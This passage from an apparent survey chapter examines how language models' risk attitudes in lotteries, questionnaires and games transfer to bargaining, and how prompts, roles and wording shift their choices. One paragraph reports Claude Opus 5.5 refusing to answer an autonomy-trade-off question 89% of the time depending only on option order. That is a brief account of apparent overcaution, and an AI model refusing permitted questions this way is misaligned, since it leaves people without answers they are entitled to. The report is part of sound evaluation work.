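Replacing the risk of breakdown with a certain loss is the most direct test of risk aversion, and it takes only a small change to the prompt. Liang and Xu point out that a discount factor can also represent the chance that talks continue, but their agents saw it as a certain reduction in payoff. An expected-value player should treat the two versions the same way. If the buyer is risk neutral and makes the first offer, a risk-averse seller with square-root utility should get $6,474 for the car when each round shrinks the surplus by 10%, but only $6,299 when each refusal carries a 10% risk of ending the talks.

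In both versions, a strict maximin seller takes the first offer above $6,000, and so does a seller who is eager to please. The last-offer test doesn't distinguish them either if both ask for $6,100, so the researcher also has to vary the tone of the messages. She should repeat all the tests with the agent as buyer, since the results for Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B suggest that a model can concede easily in one role and bargain hard in the other.

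## Risk attitudes in lotteries, and whether they carry over to games

The price an agent negotiates depends on its caution, its skill, its eagerness to please and its guesses about the other side. A lottery removes all of these except caution. If a model's answers to lotteries predicted how it bargains, a designer could measure its attitude to risk once, with a few hundred questions, and use the result in any game.

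### Turning answers into a risk attitude

Researchers usually measure risk attitudes by offering a player a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then raising the sure amount until the player switches to it. Economists call the switch point the player's *certainty equivalent*. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and nothing otherwise, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times. An expected-value player's certainty equivalent for this gamble is 10 tokens.

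GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens. To fit a utility curve, suppose that x tokens are worth x^r to the player. At the switch point, the two options have the same expected utility:

$$7.57^r = 0.5 \times 20^r, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(7.57/20)} \approx 0.71$$

GPT-4.1 falls between an expected-value player, who has an r of 1, and the square-root player from earlier sections, who has an r of 0.5. The square-root player would switch at 5 tokens, the bottom of the range. A more cautious player would take the sure amount every time, so this test can't distinguish that player from a maximin player.

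The curve implies that 20 tokens are worth less than twice as much as 10. But GPT-4.1's answer also fits a player who values every token equally and gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.38, as in Buchak's theory. More gambles of the same kind don't help. If a gamble pays G with probability p and nothing otherwise, the curve predicts a switch point of

$$(p\,G^r)^{1/r} = p^{1/r}\,G$$

A player with a straight-line utility who gives every probability p the weight p^1.4 has the same switch points as the player with the curved utility, for every prize and probability. The two explanations predict different switch points only when the gamble has two positive prizes. For an even chance of 20 or 10 tokens, curved utility puts the switch at 14.8 tokens and probability weighting puts it at 13.8.

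This matters for forecasts because the curve describes how much the player values extra tokens, while the weights describe how she treats risk. Caution that comes from the curve may disappear when she bargains over something else. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two, but they reasonably argue that a model which maximises the expected number of tokens is probably risk neutral. Otherwise, each extra token would have to be worth more to it than the last, by just enough to offset its risk aversion.

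Another method is the DOSPERT questionnaire, in which people rate how likely they are to do each of 30 activities, such as whitewater rafting or disagreeing with an authority figure, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is the average rating. Language models differ systematically from one another in their answers, even though they can't do activities like rafting.

### How close models come to expected value

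OpenAI's full-size models moved towards expected value over time. Their switch point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model that gambles at 9 and takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10 gets a fitted switch point of about 9.5. A slightly cautious player with an r of 0.9 gets the same switch point, so "risk neutral" here covers any r from about 0.87 to 1.

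Answers also became less sensitive to the format of the question, though not for every model. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed how they elicited the choice, Claude Opus 5's switch point moved by up to 1.46 tokens, while the switch points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2. These figures measure spread, so they indicate that Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

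Larger stakes made the frontier models more cautious. Each of these gambles offered a prize of either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value. The table shows how far below the expected value each model switched. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Player | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
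| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Square-root player | 7% | 7% |
| Maximin player | 50% | 50% |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 was about halfway between an expected-value player and a maximin player. It took much more risk at small stakes, so a designer who tested it only there would have overestimated how much risk it would take at high stakes.

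Some models were also more cautious when they played for a person. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and at 7.76 when it played for a person. Opus 5's switch point fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. An agent that divides land or sells a car usually acts for someone else, so the score for the model's own tokens may be the wrong one to use.

Mikaelson and colleagues then embedded similar choices in 13 realistic scenarios. Most models stayed close to expected value, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. Not all of these choices reveal an attitude to risk, because a player who doesn't want more of the prize can turn down a gamble without being cautious. In one scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained that it didn't value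 independent decisions for their own sake.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt presented the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. The paper's introduction describes the refusals as "more extreme risk aversion", but risk aversion wouldn't depend on the order, and Mikaelson and colleagues themselves suspect a reaction to the wording.

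Newer models apparently moved towards expected value because they treat these questions as calculations. Two other language models classified the written reasoning, and among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change, since most of the older models also calculated the expected value correctly and then chose differently because of the scenario. Treating the questions as calculations makes the newer models' answers predictable, but it doesn't show that they would treat a bargaining problem in the same way.

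### Lotteries and questionnaires rank models differently

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* compares the methods across models. Of its 54 models, 29 passed checks of basic economic reasoning and consistency. These 29 responded to two questionnaires and two sets of lotteries. The small lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10. The large ones had prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, and the $1 billion prize had a probability of 1%.

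The scores for six of the models show the problem. A higher questionnaire score means more willingness to take risks. The last column shows how far each model's switch points fell below the expected value on average across the large lotteries.

| Model | Questionnaire (1 to 7) | Shortfall in large lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.94 | 5% |
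| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 42% |

Grok 4.3 was the boldest of the 29 models in the large lotteries and Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious, although their questionnaire scores were almost the same. Across all 29 models, questionnaire scores and lottery scores were not significantly correlated.

The questionnaire predicted advice better than the lotteries did. The researchers asked models to choose between two replies to people's real dilemmas, a bolder one by Grok 4.20 and a more careful one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Questionnaire scores explained 28% of the variation in the models' preferences, compared with less than 2% among people. Lottery scores did not predict the advice that models preferred or the advice they wrote.

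The small lotteries were almost certain to be a poor predictor, because 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as an expected-value player would, and a measure that barely varies can't predict much. Scores on the large lotteries varied more, so their failure to predict is more informative.

GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall was 39% in the large lotteries, but its results were near-neutral in the other study, where the shortfall reached only 8% at the highest stakes. Much of the gap comes from the choice of gambles, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A player with an r of 0.8 would have a shortfall of about 38% in the large lotteries, because two of the five offer a 1% chance of an enormous prize and otherwise nothing. The same player would fall only about 3% short in the dollar gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, where even the lower prize is half the expected value. The prompts also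 differed, since the large lotteries were presented as a user's request for advice.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion using quite different tasks. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through hidden wind, assigned priorities to emergency patients and managed an investment portfolio. They rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels of boldness, then fitted a curve relating boldness to rated danger. The curve's average height, called the *bias*, measures how boldly the player acts overall. Its slope, called the *sensitivity*, measures how strongly the player reacts to more danger.

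Five of the six models ranked in the same order of bias in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving it out after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but three random rankings would put any five of the six models in the same order less than once in 2,000 tries. The order of sensitivity changed from task to task. A designer could therefore predict which of two models would be bolder more easily than how much either would react to a change in the odds, and would need to predict both to forecast how the models bargain.

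The bias also depends on how a model uses the danger scale. If two models act identically but one rates everything 20 points more dangerous, that model will appear bolder because it seems to accept more danger. In the drone task, the players rated the danger after the flight, so their ratings may partly reflect how the flight went.

The studies also measure consistency differently. Sun and colleagues found that the ranking of the models was stable, while Mikaelson and colleagues asked whether each model stayed at the same level. Four models that all switch at 9.5 tokens are perfectly consistent in level, but they are tied, so there is no ranking to compare.

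### When the odds depend on another player

*Sparks of Rationality* gives one reason to doubt that lottery scores transfer to games. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B followed expected value almost exactly when it knew the odds. Its fitted r was about 1, it took stated probabilities nearly at face value, and it showed little extra aversion to losses. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. Opponents in bargaining rarely announce their acceptance thresholds, so an agent like this could look like an expected-value player in lotteries with known odds and still make cautious offers.

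In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game that combines stated odds with uncertainty about other players. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches at least 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, then with probability p, everyone loses everything. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

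Strict maximin makes no prediction here when p is above zero. The other five may pay nothing, and one player can add at most 40 of the 120 units, so every plan could end with zero. Paying becomes the safe choice only for a player who is sure that the others will pay 20 each. She then compares 20 units for certain with a chance of 1 − p of keeping all 40. With utility x^r, she pays if

$$20^r \ge (1-p)\,40^r, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad r \le \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

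An expected-value player pays once the risk reaches 50%, a player with GPT-4.1's r of 0.71 pays at 39%, and a square-root player pays at 29%. A player who pays when the risk is only 10% must have an r of about 0.15 or less, which Huynh and colleagues express as a relative risk aversion (1 − r) of at least 0.85. In the token lottery, a player with an r of 0.15 would accept about 0.2 tokens in place of a 50% chance of 20. A player with any doubt that the others will pay would have to be even more cautious to pay at 10% risk, because she could pay and still lose everything.

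Each of five models played ten games against copies of itself at every level of risk. The table shows the average amount each copy paid over the whole game. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
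|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four models paid even when there was no risk. Without risk, players keep whatever they don't pay and their payments help nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying. If the models pay at a 10% risk for the same reason, those payments aren't evidence of extreme caution either. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

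Once the prompt stated the goal, Haiku and Gemini paid almost nothing without risk and a full share at a risk of 10%. This looks like maximin play by an agent that trusts the others to pay, but it also fits a simple rule such as "pay your share if anything could go wrong". Luna behaved more like an expected-value player, since it paid much less at 10% than at 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were close to risk-neutral in the token lottery at every size. If Luna resembles them, a lottery score would have predicted its play when the prompt stated the goal, but would have been far off with the original prompt, where Luna paid a full share at every positive level of risk.

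In separate questions, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly identified which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments didn't. These results are consistent with either a very cautious player or an agent that calculates when asked a question but follows a habit when it has to move.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five programs with fixed rules. For four of the models, the type of program explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while the level of risk, including its interaction with the type of program, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always gave the best response. These four models responded to the other players but hardly to the level of risk, whereas a lottery measures only the response to risk.

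Some payments made no sense under any attitude to risk. When the programs paid nothing, the target soon became impossible to reach, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each paid more than 11 units after that point. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may account for part of this. Stronger models might also do better, since all five are production models of the kind companies deploy in large numbers, and two ran without reasoning.

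### Fitting player types in matrix games

A matrix game gives each player a list of moves and states the payoffs for every combination, which makes it a natural bridge between lotteries and bargaining. Researchers often compare play with *level-k* rules, which include the Naïve rule (level 1) and L2 (level 2) from the Arizona experiment. Level 0 moves at random, and each higher level chooses the best reply to the one below. Suppose the agent chooses a row of this table and the opponent chooses left or right at the same time:

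| Agent's move | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 70 |

The opponent gets 40 points for playing left and 60 for playing right, whatever the agent does. A maximin player chooses A. A level-1 player assumes left and right are equally likely and chooses B, which averages 60 points. A level-2 player, or anyone else who realizes the opponent will play right, chooses C, which is also the equilibrium move. B and C both maximize expected value, but under different beliefs about what the opponent will do. A good fit to level 1 therefore isn't evidence against expected-value play. Choosing A doesn't prove that an agent is playing maximin either, since a level-1 player with a ρ above about 0.013 would also choose A.

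Many games can't distinguish the types. If one move is better than another whatever the opponent does, its worst case is better too, so maximin and expected value agree. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy also has the highest security level once players may randomise. In a game with two moves each and payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, maximin and level 1 never clearly disagree. Maximin avoids the move that could pay 1. That move's payoffs add up to at most 5, and when they do, the other move's payoffs are 2 and 3, which also add up to 5, so level 1 never strictly prefers the move that maximin avoids.

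*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 144 matrix games, grouped by how many steps of reasoning about the opponent lead to an equilibrium. It compares choices across games using a reference move in each one, which is the maximin move when its other criteria don't pick one out. The paper uses maximin only as a label, not as a theory of how models play. For a test of player types, the payoffs in such games matter more than the number of games.

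*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses maximin as a baseline. The researchers trained a model on newly generated games, either by showing it equilibrium strategies or by rewarding strategies that were hard to exploit. On games with five moves per player, always choosing the maximin move scored 28% and mixing all moves equally scored 4%. Both training methods did better. The untrained model retrieved memorised answers for games with familiar names. A player type fitted to a model's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore reflect memorised answers, so the fit should use unnamed games with unfamiliar payoffs.

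### From a lottery score to a bargaining forecast

Suppose a model follows expected value in every lottery. A designer predicts that when the model plays the car seller with one last offer, it will ask for $6,700, which has a 70% chance of acceptance, instead of the safe $6,100. Her prediction depends on all of the following.

| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lottery answers express a preference, not just a calculation | Doubtful for small prizes, where many models give the textbook answer |
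| The preference survives a change of stakes, prize or beneficiary | Holds for GPT-5.6 Sol in most token gambles, fails for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 |
| The designer knows what odds the agent expects | Easy to arrange by stating the odds, but real opponents don't supply them |
| The agent treats a 70% chance that a person accepts like a 70% chance in a random draw | No direct test in these studies |
| The size of the risk affects its move in a game | Weak or absent for most models in the collective game |
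| No habit or concern for others decides the move first | Often false, as the payments at zero risk show |

These studies lack a comparison between facing a person and facing a random draw. Wang and colleagues gave the same models a risk task and an ultimatum game, but they tested too few models to estimate a correlation. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B also played as ultimatum responder and as dictator, but neither role involves a risk of rejection. The collective game by Huynh and colleagues comes closest to testing strategic risk, but they didn't give their five models a separate lottery.

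An experiment could use the car seller's four prices to test whether an agent's risk attitude in lotteries carries over to bargaining. In one version, a random draw decides whether the sale goes through, with stated odds. In another, the prompt gives the same odds as the share of past buyers who accepted each price. In a third, the agent knows only that the buyer is a person, and the researcher asks it in separate runs to estimate the odds that the buyer will accept each price. If an agent asks for $6,700 in the first two versions and $6,100 in the third, its estimates would show whether it asks for less because it expects refusals or because it dislikes unknown odds.

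With 29 models, the correlation between the lottery score and the asking price would have to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The lotteries would need large prizes, because with small ones too many models would tie at expected value. The car would need a similarly large price, because the frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose.

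## How far prompts, roles and wording move the choice

An agent's lottery score can predict its asking price only if both stay much the same from week to week and under instructions written by different people. Bargaining platforms don't control those instructions. The person who deploys an agent writes some of them, and the company that runs the model often adds a long system prompt.

### Four meanings of "stable"

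A researcher who calls a model stable may mean any of the following:

- It repeats its answer when she reruns the same prompt.
- It keeps its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- It follows the same rule in another role or against another opponent.
- It follows the same rule in another task.

Imagine a model that faces the earlier choice between a sure 50 points and a 90% chance of 100, with 20 otherwise.

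| Situation | Safe choices in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, sure option first | 98 |
| Same prompt, a day later | 97 |
| Same options, gamble first | 41 |
| Same options, but the model advises a person | 12 |
| One last offer for the car, with stated odds | 3 |

The model's caution depends on the prompt. With the original prompt, it looks close to a maximin player, but swapping the options removes most of the caution, and in the car sale it asks for $6,700, as an expected-value player would. More runs of the original prompt wouldn't reveal this dependence.

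Rewording the prompt should not change an agent's move, but a new role or task may call for a different move under the same decision rule. For example, a maximin player who offers half as proposer and accepts $1 as responder is consistent.

### One dictator game, eight system prompts

*Benevolent Dictators?* tested rewording directly, using ten equivalent requests to divide $10. It gave each request ten times to each of eight models, mostly small or older, under each of eight system prompts. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products.

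The short prompts changed little, except for Mixtral. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B markedly more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same to the last three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. (The paper also lists Llama among the models that barely reacted to system prompts, so its result is unclear.)

Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. DeepSeek V3 did too when the amount or currency changed, but its own company's prompt moved it away from an even split. Gemini was erratic, giving away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount rose, whereas people tend to become less generous.

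The same model may therefore choose a different split in the dictator game when a user reaches it through another app, even if the user's prompt is identical. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency doesn't show what type of player it is either, because a model that always answers "half" is perfectly consistent.

### Adviser, player and currency trader

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the model's role instead. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, they had ten open-weight models play the dictator game. The model either advised "Player A", acted as Player A, or divided the money between itself and the person writing the prompt. The table shows the share their regressions predict the model will give away when it states no rationale.

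| Model | Advises Player A | Acts as Player A | Divides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

An adviser has less right to be generous with someone else's money, which could explain why Scout recommended giving almost nothing but gave nearly half when it played for itself. It's harder to explain why Mistral Small 3.1 gave an unnamed Player B almost three times as much as it gave the user. The size of the pot hardly mattered for any model.

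Eight of the models also played what Cook and colleagues call the pie game, in which Player B may take either part. This is divide-and-choose with money, so LLM agents have played the divider, though only with a good that both sides value identically. Player B will take the larger part, so a maximin player and an expected-value player should both cut in half. Seven of the eight models cut within about five points of half in every role, and their cuts varied by no more than about four points between roles. Gemma 3 gave away nothing as dictator but cut almost evenly here, so it doesn't simply halve out of habit. Role evidently matters much more when the best choice depends on what the player wants than when every player should cut in half.

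The researchers then disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer a buyer a discount, and gets the full $100,000 if the buyer refuses. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Other models' offers also moved towards zero as the disguise made the other side more anonymous and the sharing less obvious. The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise works partly because they draw less on training text about dictator games. An agent that shares generously in a laboratory game may therefore be much less generous when selling a car.

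Personas had less effect. Descriptions of 60 invented people explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts but at most 6% in six other models. Moving a description between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's gift by 18.5 percentage points.

Preferences were less consistent in a second task, where the model played an unemployed worker who accepted or rejected wage offers. Cook and colleagues used these decisions to infer a discount factor, a measure of patience. For a single model and prompt, the estimate typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages and benefits, although these should not affect a worker's patience. Presenting the problem as a job search instead of the sale of an asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

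### Instructions, examples and training

A person who wants an agent to share her attitude to risk can describe that attitude, give examples, or have the model trained. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared these methods on six small models. Two were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Two were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests, and two had extra training in mathematics or reasoning.

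The scores below come from a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which 18 or less counts as low and 33 or more as high. Each tone had five wordings. The last column shows how many of the model's choices in a separate set of choices between two lotteries were predicted by the best-fitting utility function. Guessing would get about half right.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
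|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 60% |

With neutral prompts, all six models looked like average investors. Between the cautious and aggressive prompts, the two instruction-tuned models differed by 27 to 29 points, and the two specialised models by only 8 to 10. The instruction-tuned models were also the most predictable, so a model can be easy to steer and still follow a coherent rule under any one prompt.

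The low figure for R1-Distill is weak evidence that reasoning makes choices incoherent, because Wang and colleagues cut off every reply after 50 tokens, which leaves a reasoning model hardly any room to reason.

Prompts can control the direction in which a model's choices change, but not how far. Wang and colleagues tried to control the size of the change by putting up to 40 of a target player's choices in the prompt and asking the model to choose the same way, but adding examples didn't improve accuracy. Training the model did work, and with the better of two methods, which teaches the model to prefer the target's answer over the alternative, it reproduced 85–98% of the target's choices in new lotteries. Even someone who knew the target's utility function would have predicted only 94–99.9% of them, because the choices were partly random.

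However, training on lotteries changed answers about money on the DOSPERT questionnaire much more than answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. So anyone who trains an agent on lotteries would still have to check how it bargains.

### Reasonable and unreasonable sensitivity

An agent should change its play when a prompt reveals what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. If the sister writes that she couldn't bear to lose the vineyard, she wants a safe cut, and an agent that ignored her would be useless however stable its play was. A negotiator should likewise settle sooner if its prompt says that delay is costly. Abels and colleagues gave three models 24 sets of priorities in plain language, and the priorities they inferred from the models' play broadly matched the instructions.

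A useful test of a change to a prompt is whether the principal would mind it. She would mind if the software replaced "play safe" with "take risks", but not if it listed the same options in a different order.

Order matters most in close decisions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. They showed seven open-weight models each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often each model picked the same position both times.

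| Pair of portfolios | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| About equally good by the model's own standards | 42% |

Asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing strengthened the position bias in all four. Small shifts of the divider's fence also create close decisions, so an agent that seems to refuse every gamble may just be taking the first option listed. The direction of the bias varies by model. In a test of how much weight models give to another person's payoff, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that reversing the options lowered the measured weight for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised it for GPT-5.4.

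Layout can also change a model's measured attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimate the average return a model would need to swap a portfolio with a 5% average return and a 10% standard deviation for one with a 30% standard deviation. Llama 3.1 8B would need 13.8% under the original wording, 10.1% under a slightly different wording, and 5.1% when the prompt used a compact layout. So Llama is either quite cautious or almost indifferent to risk, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4 31B would need 8.8%, 9.3% and 8.8% under the same three prompts.

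Some changes in presentation may be relevant to the choice. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic dilemmas, several models, including Gemini 3 Flash and models in the GPT-5 family, chose the best outcome for everyone 15 to 30 percentage points less often. The choices of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The numbers give information that a good player should use, but they also make the situation look like a textbook game. Laboratory games nearly always include such numbers, so their results may overstate how selfishly some agents would play elsewhere.

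An agent can also respond too little to its user's attitude to risk. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, the models' own questionnaire scores predicted how bold their advice was, while the scores of the people asking for it had no detectable effect. The paper presents this as reassuring, because the models weren't telling people what they wanted to hear, but it's a drawback for someone who wants an agent to act on her attitude to risk. The askers may still have had some influence, since the two estimated effects were close (0.051 for the models' scores and 0.032 for the askers', with standard errors of about 0.024).

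### No type, or a type for each prompt

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports how strongly models follow a value already filled in for them. It concludes that the wording used to present the value matters more than which model is used, so a single prompt cannot establish that a model is a stable type of player. Part of the effect may be reasonable, though. Models followed the suggested value more when the wording resembled an instruction than when it resembled a permission, as an obedient agent should.

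One could go further and argue that such shifts show that a model has no type at all. The alternative is that the type belongs to the model and the prompt together. To see what each position predicts, let y be the average payoff that model m gives up for safety under prompt p in game g:

$$y_{mpg} = a_m + b_p + c_{mp} + e_{mpg}$$

Here a is the model's own tendency, b is the effect that a prompt has on every model, c is one model's particular reaction to one prompt, and e is everything else, including differences between games. A designer can give each model a single label only if a is the largest term. If models have no type, e is the largest term, and even a careful test of one model with one prompt does little to predict how it will play the next game. If each combination of model and prompt has its own type, e is small, and the designer needs a new test after changing the prompt but not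 after changing the payoffs.

Llama 3.1 8B fits the second position well. Its attitude to risk changed drastically between layouts, but within each layout a single formula explained 75–89% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one portfolio to the other. A model's own tendency has some influence too. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, the link between 29 models' questionnaire answers and their advice held under three wordings, provided the models did a moderate amount of reasoning.

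But a pair's type may not extend to very different tasks. Without any persona, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in standard choice tasks, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the three games. The estimates carried over better from one game to another, so the second position seems right for families of similar tasks.

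This is fairly good news for the person who deploys an agent, because she can test her own prompt in a few similar negotiations. The platform's designer doesn't see the prompts or, in many cases, the models. She faces a mix of agent types that could change overnight if a popular app rewrites its system prompt.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

If agents' types are hard to pin down, a designer might still hope that agents behave like people, which can mean matching people's average offer, the spread of their offers or their response to incentives. Suppose half of human proposers offer $30 out of $100 and the other half offer $50. A model that always offers $40 matches their average but not their spread, while a model that offers $30 in half its runs and $50 in the rest matches both. If responders then announce that they will accept $20, many people will lower their offers, and a model that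 keeps making the same offers will no longer resemble them.

| Comparison with people | Sense tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts in *Benevolent Dictators?* | Average | Usually about 50%, against 28% for people |
| Larger sums in the same study | Response to incentives | Gemini gave a larger share, people tend to give a smaller one |
| Risk scores of 29 models and 547 people | Average and spread | Models slightly more cautious and less varied |
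| Dictator game with a more distant recipient, in Cook and colleagues | Response to the situation | Most models gave less, as people do |

The comparison of spread treats each model as one person. If most users of a platform rely on the same two or three models, their agents could vary much less than those 29 did.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* also describes a pattern of correlations as human-like, because questionnaires predicted which advice both models and people preferred, while lotteries didn't. The match is partial, since questionnaires didn't predict the advice that people wrote.

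Cook and colleagues conclude that most of their models dislike inequality more than people do. They fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula with three unknowns: the dislike of being ahead, the dislike of being behind, and random noise. Dictator gifts can't determine all three, because the formula predicts only two rates, one at which the log probability of a gift rises up to half of the pot and another at which it falls beyond that. For Phi 4, the published values of 1.48 for being ahead and 1.82 for being behind predict exactly the same gifts as values of about 0.8 and 0.2 with less noise. If Phi 4's dislike of being behind isn't negative, its dislike of being ahead must be at least 0.71, which is above the human estimate of 0.42. Its dislike of being behind could be above or below the human estimate of 0.49.

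Mechanism designers most need to know how agents respond to incentives, because a new mechanism changes those incentives. Knowing that the averages match is a poor substitute, as Qwen2.5-14B's responses in SILICA show.

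## What mechanisms promise when the assumed player is the wrong one

The simplest way to deal with unpredictable agents would be to use *truthful* rules, under which honesty is every player's best strategy. In cake-cutting, a division is fair in the sense of being *proportional* if each of the n players gets at least 1/n of the cake by her own valuation. In *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, Bu, Song and Tao prove that no mechanism can be both truthful and proportional unless it uses randomness.

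The theorem holds even for two players who want every part of the cake, and even if the mechanism may discard some cake. The proof assumes that a truthful and proportional mechanism exists, then derives what it would have to do in six related divisions. In the sixth, truthfulness leaves the second player with less than half. Truthfulness is also incompatible with guaranteeing each player 97.5% of their fair share.

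Designers therefore usually add an assumption about the players. *Nonexploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (2018) describes maximin play as the standard assumption in this literature. Under this assumption, a divider who doesn't know the chooser's preferences cuts at her own halfway point. Brams, Jones and Klamler point out in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake - Revisited* (2007) that she then gets exactly 50%, while the chooser can generally get more.

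### Weaker promises

Let t be a player's true valuation, under which the whole cake is worth 1, and let u(r, s) be the value under t of the piece she gets when she reports r and the others report s. In a truthful mechanism, u(t, s) ≥ u(r, s) for every r and s. Theorists have proposed weaker requirements, which must hold for every false report r.

| Promise | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Maximin strategy-proofness | u(t, s) ≥ u(r, s) for at least one s |
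| Risk-averse truthfulness | Either u(t, s) ≥ u(r, s) for every s, or u(r, s) < u(t, s) for some s |
| Proportional risk-averse truthfulness | The mechanism is proportional, and either u(t, s) ≥ u(r, s) for every s, or u(r, s) < 1/n for some s |
| Freedom from obvious manipulation | If r ever beats t, r has neither a better worst case nor a better best case than t |

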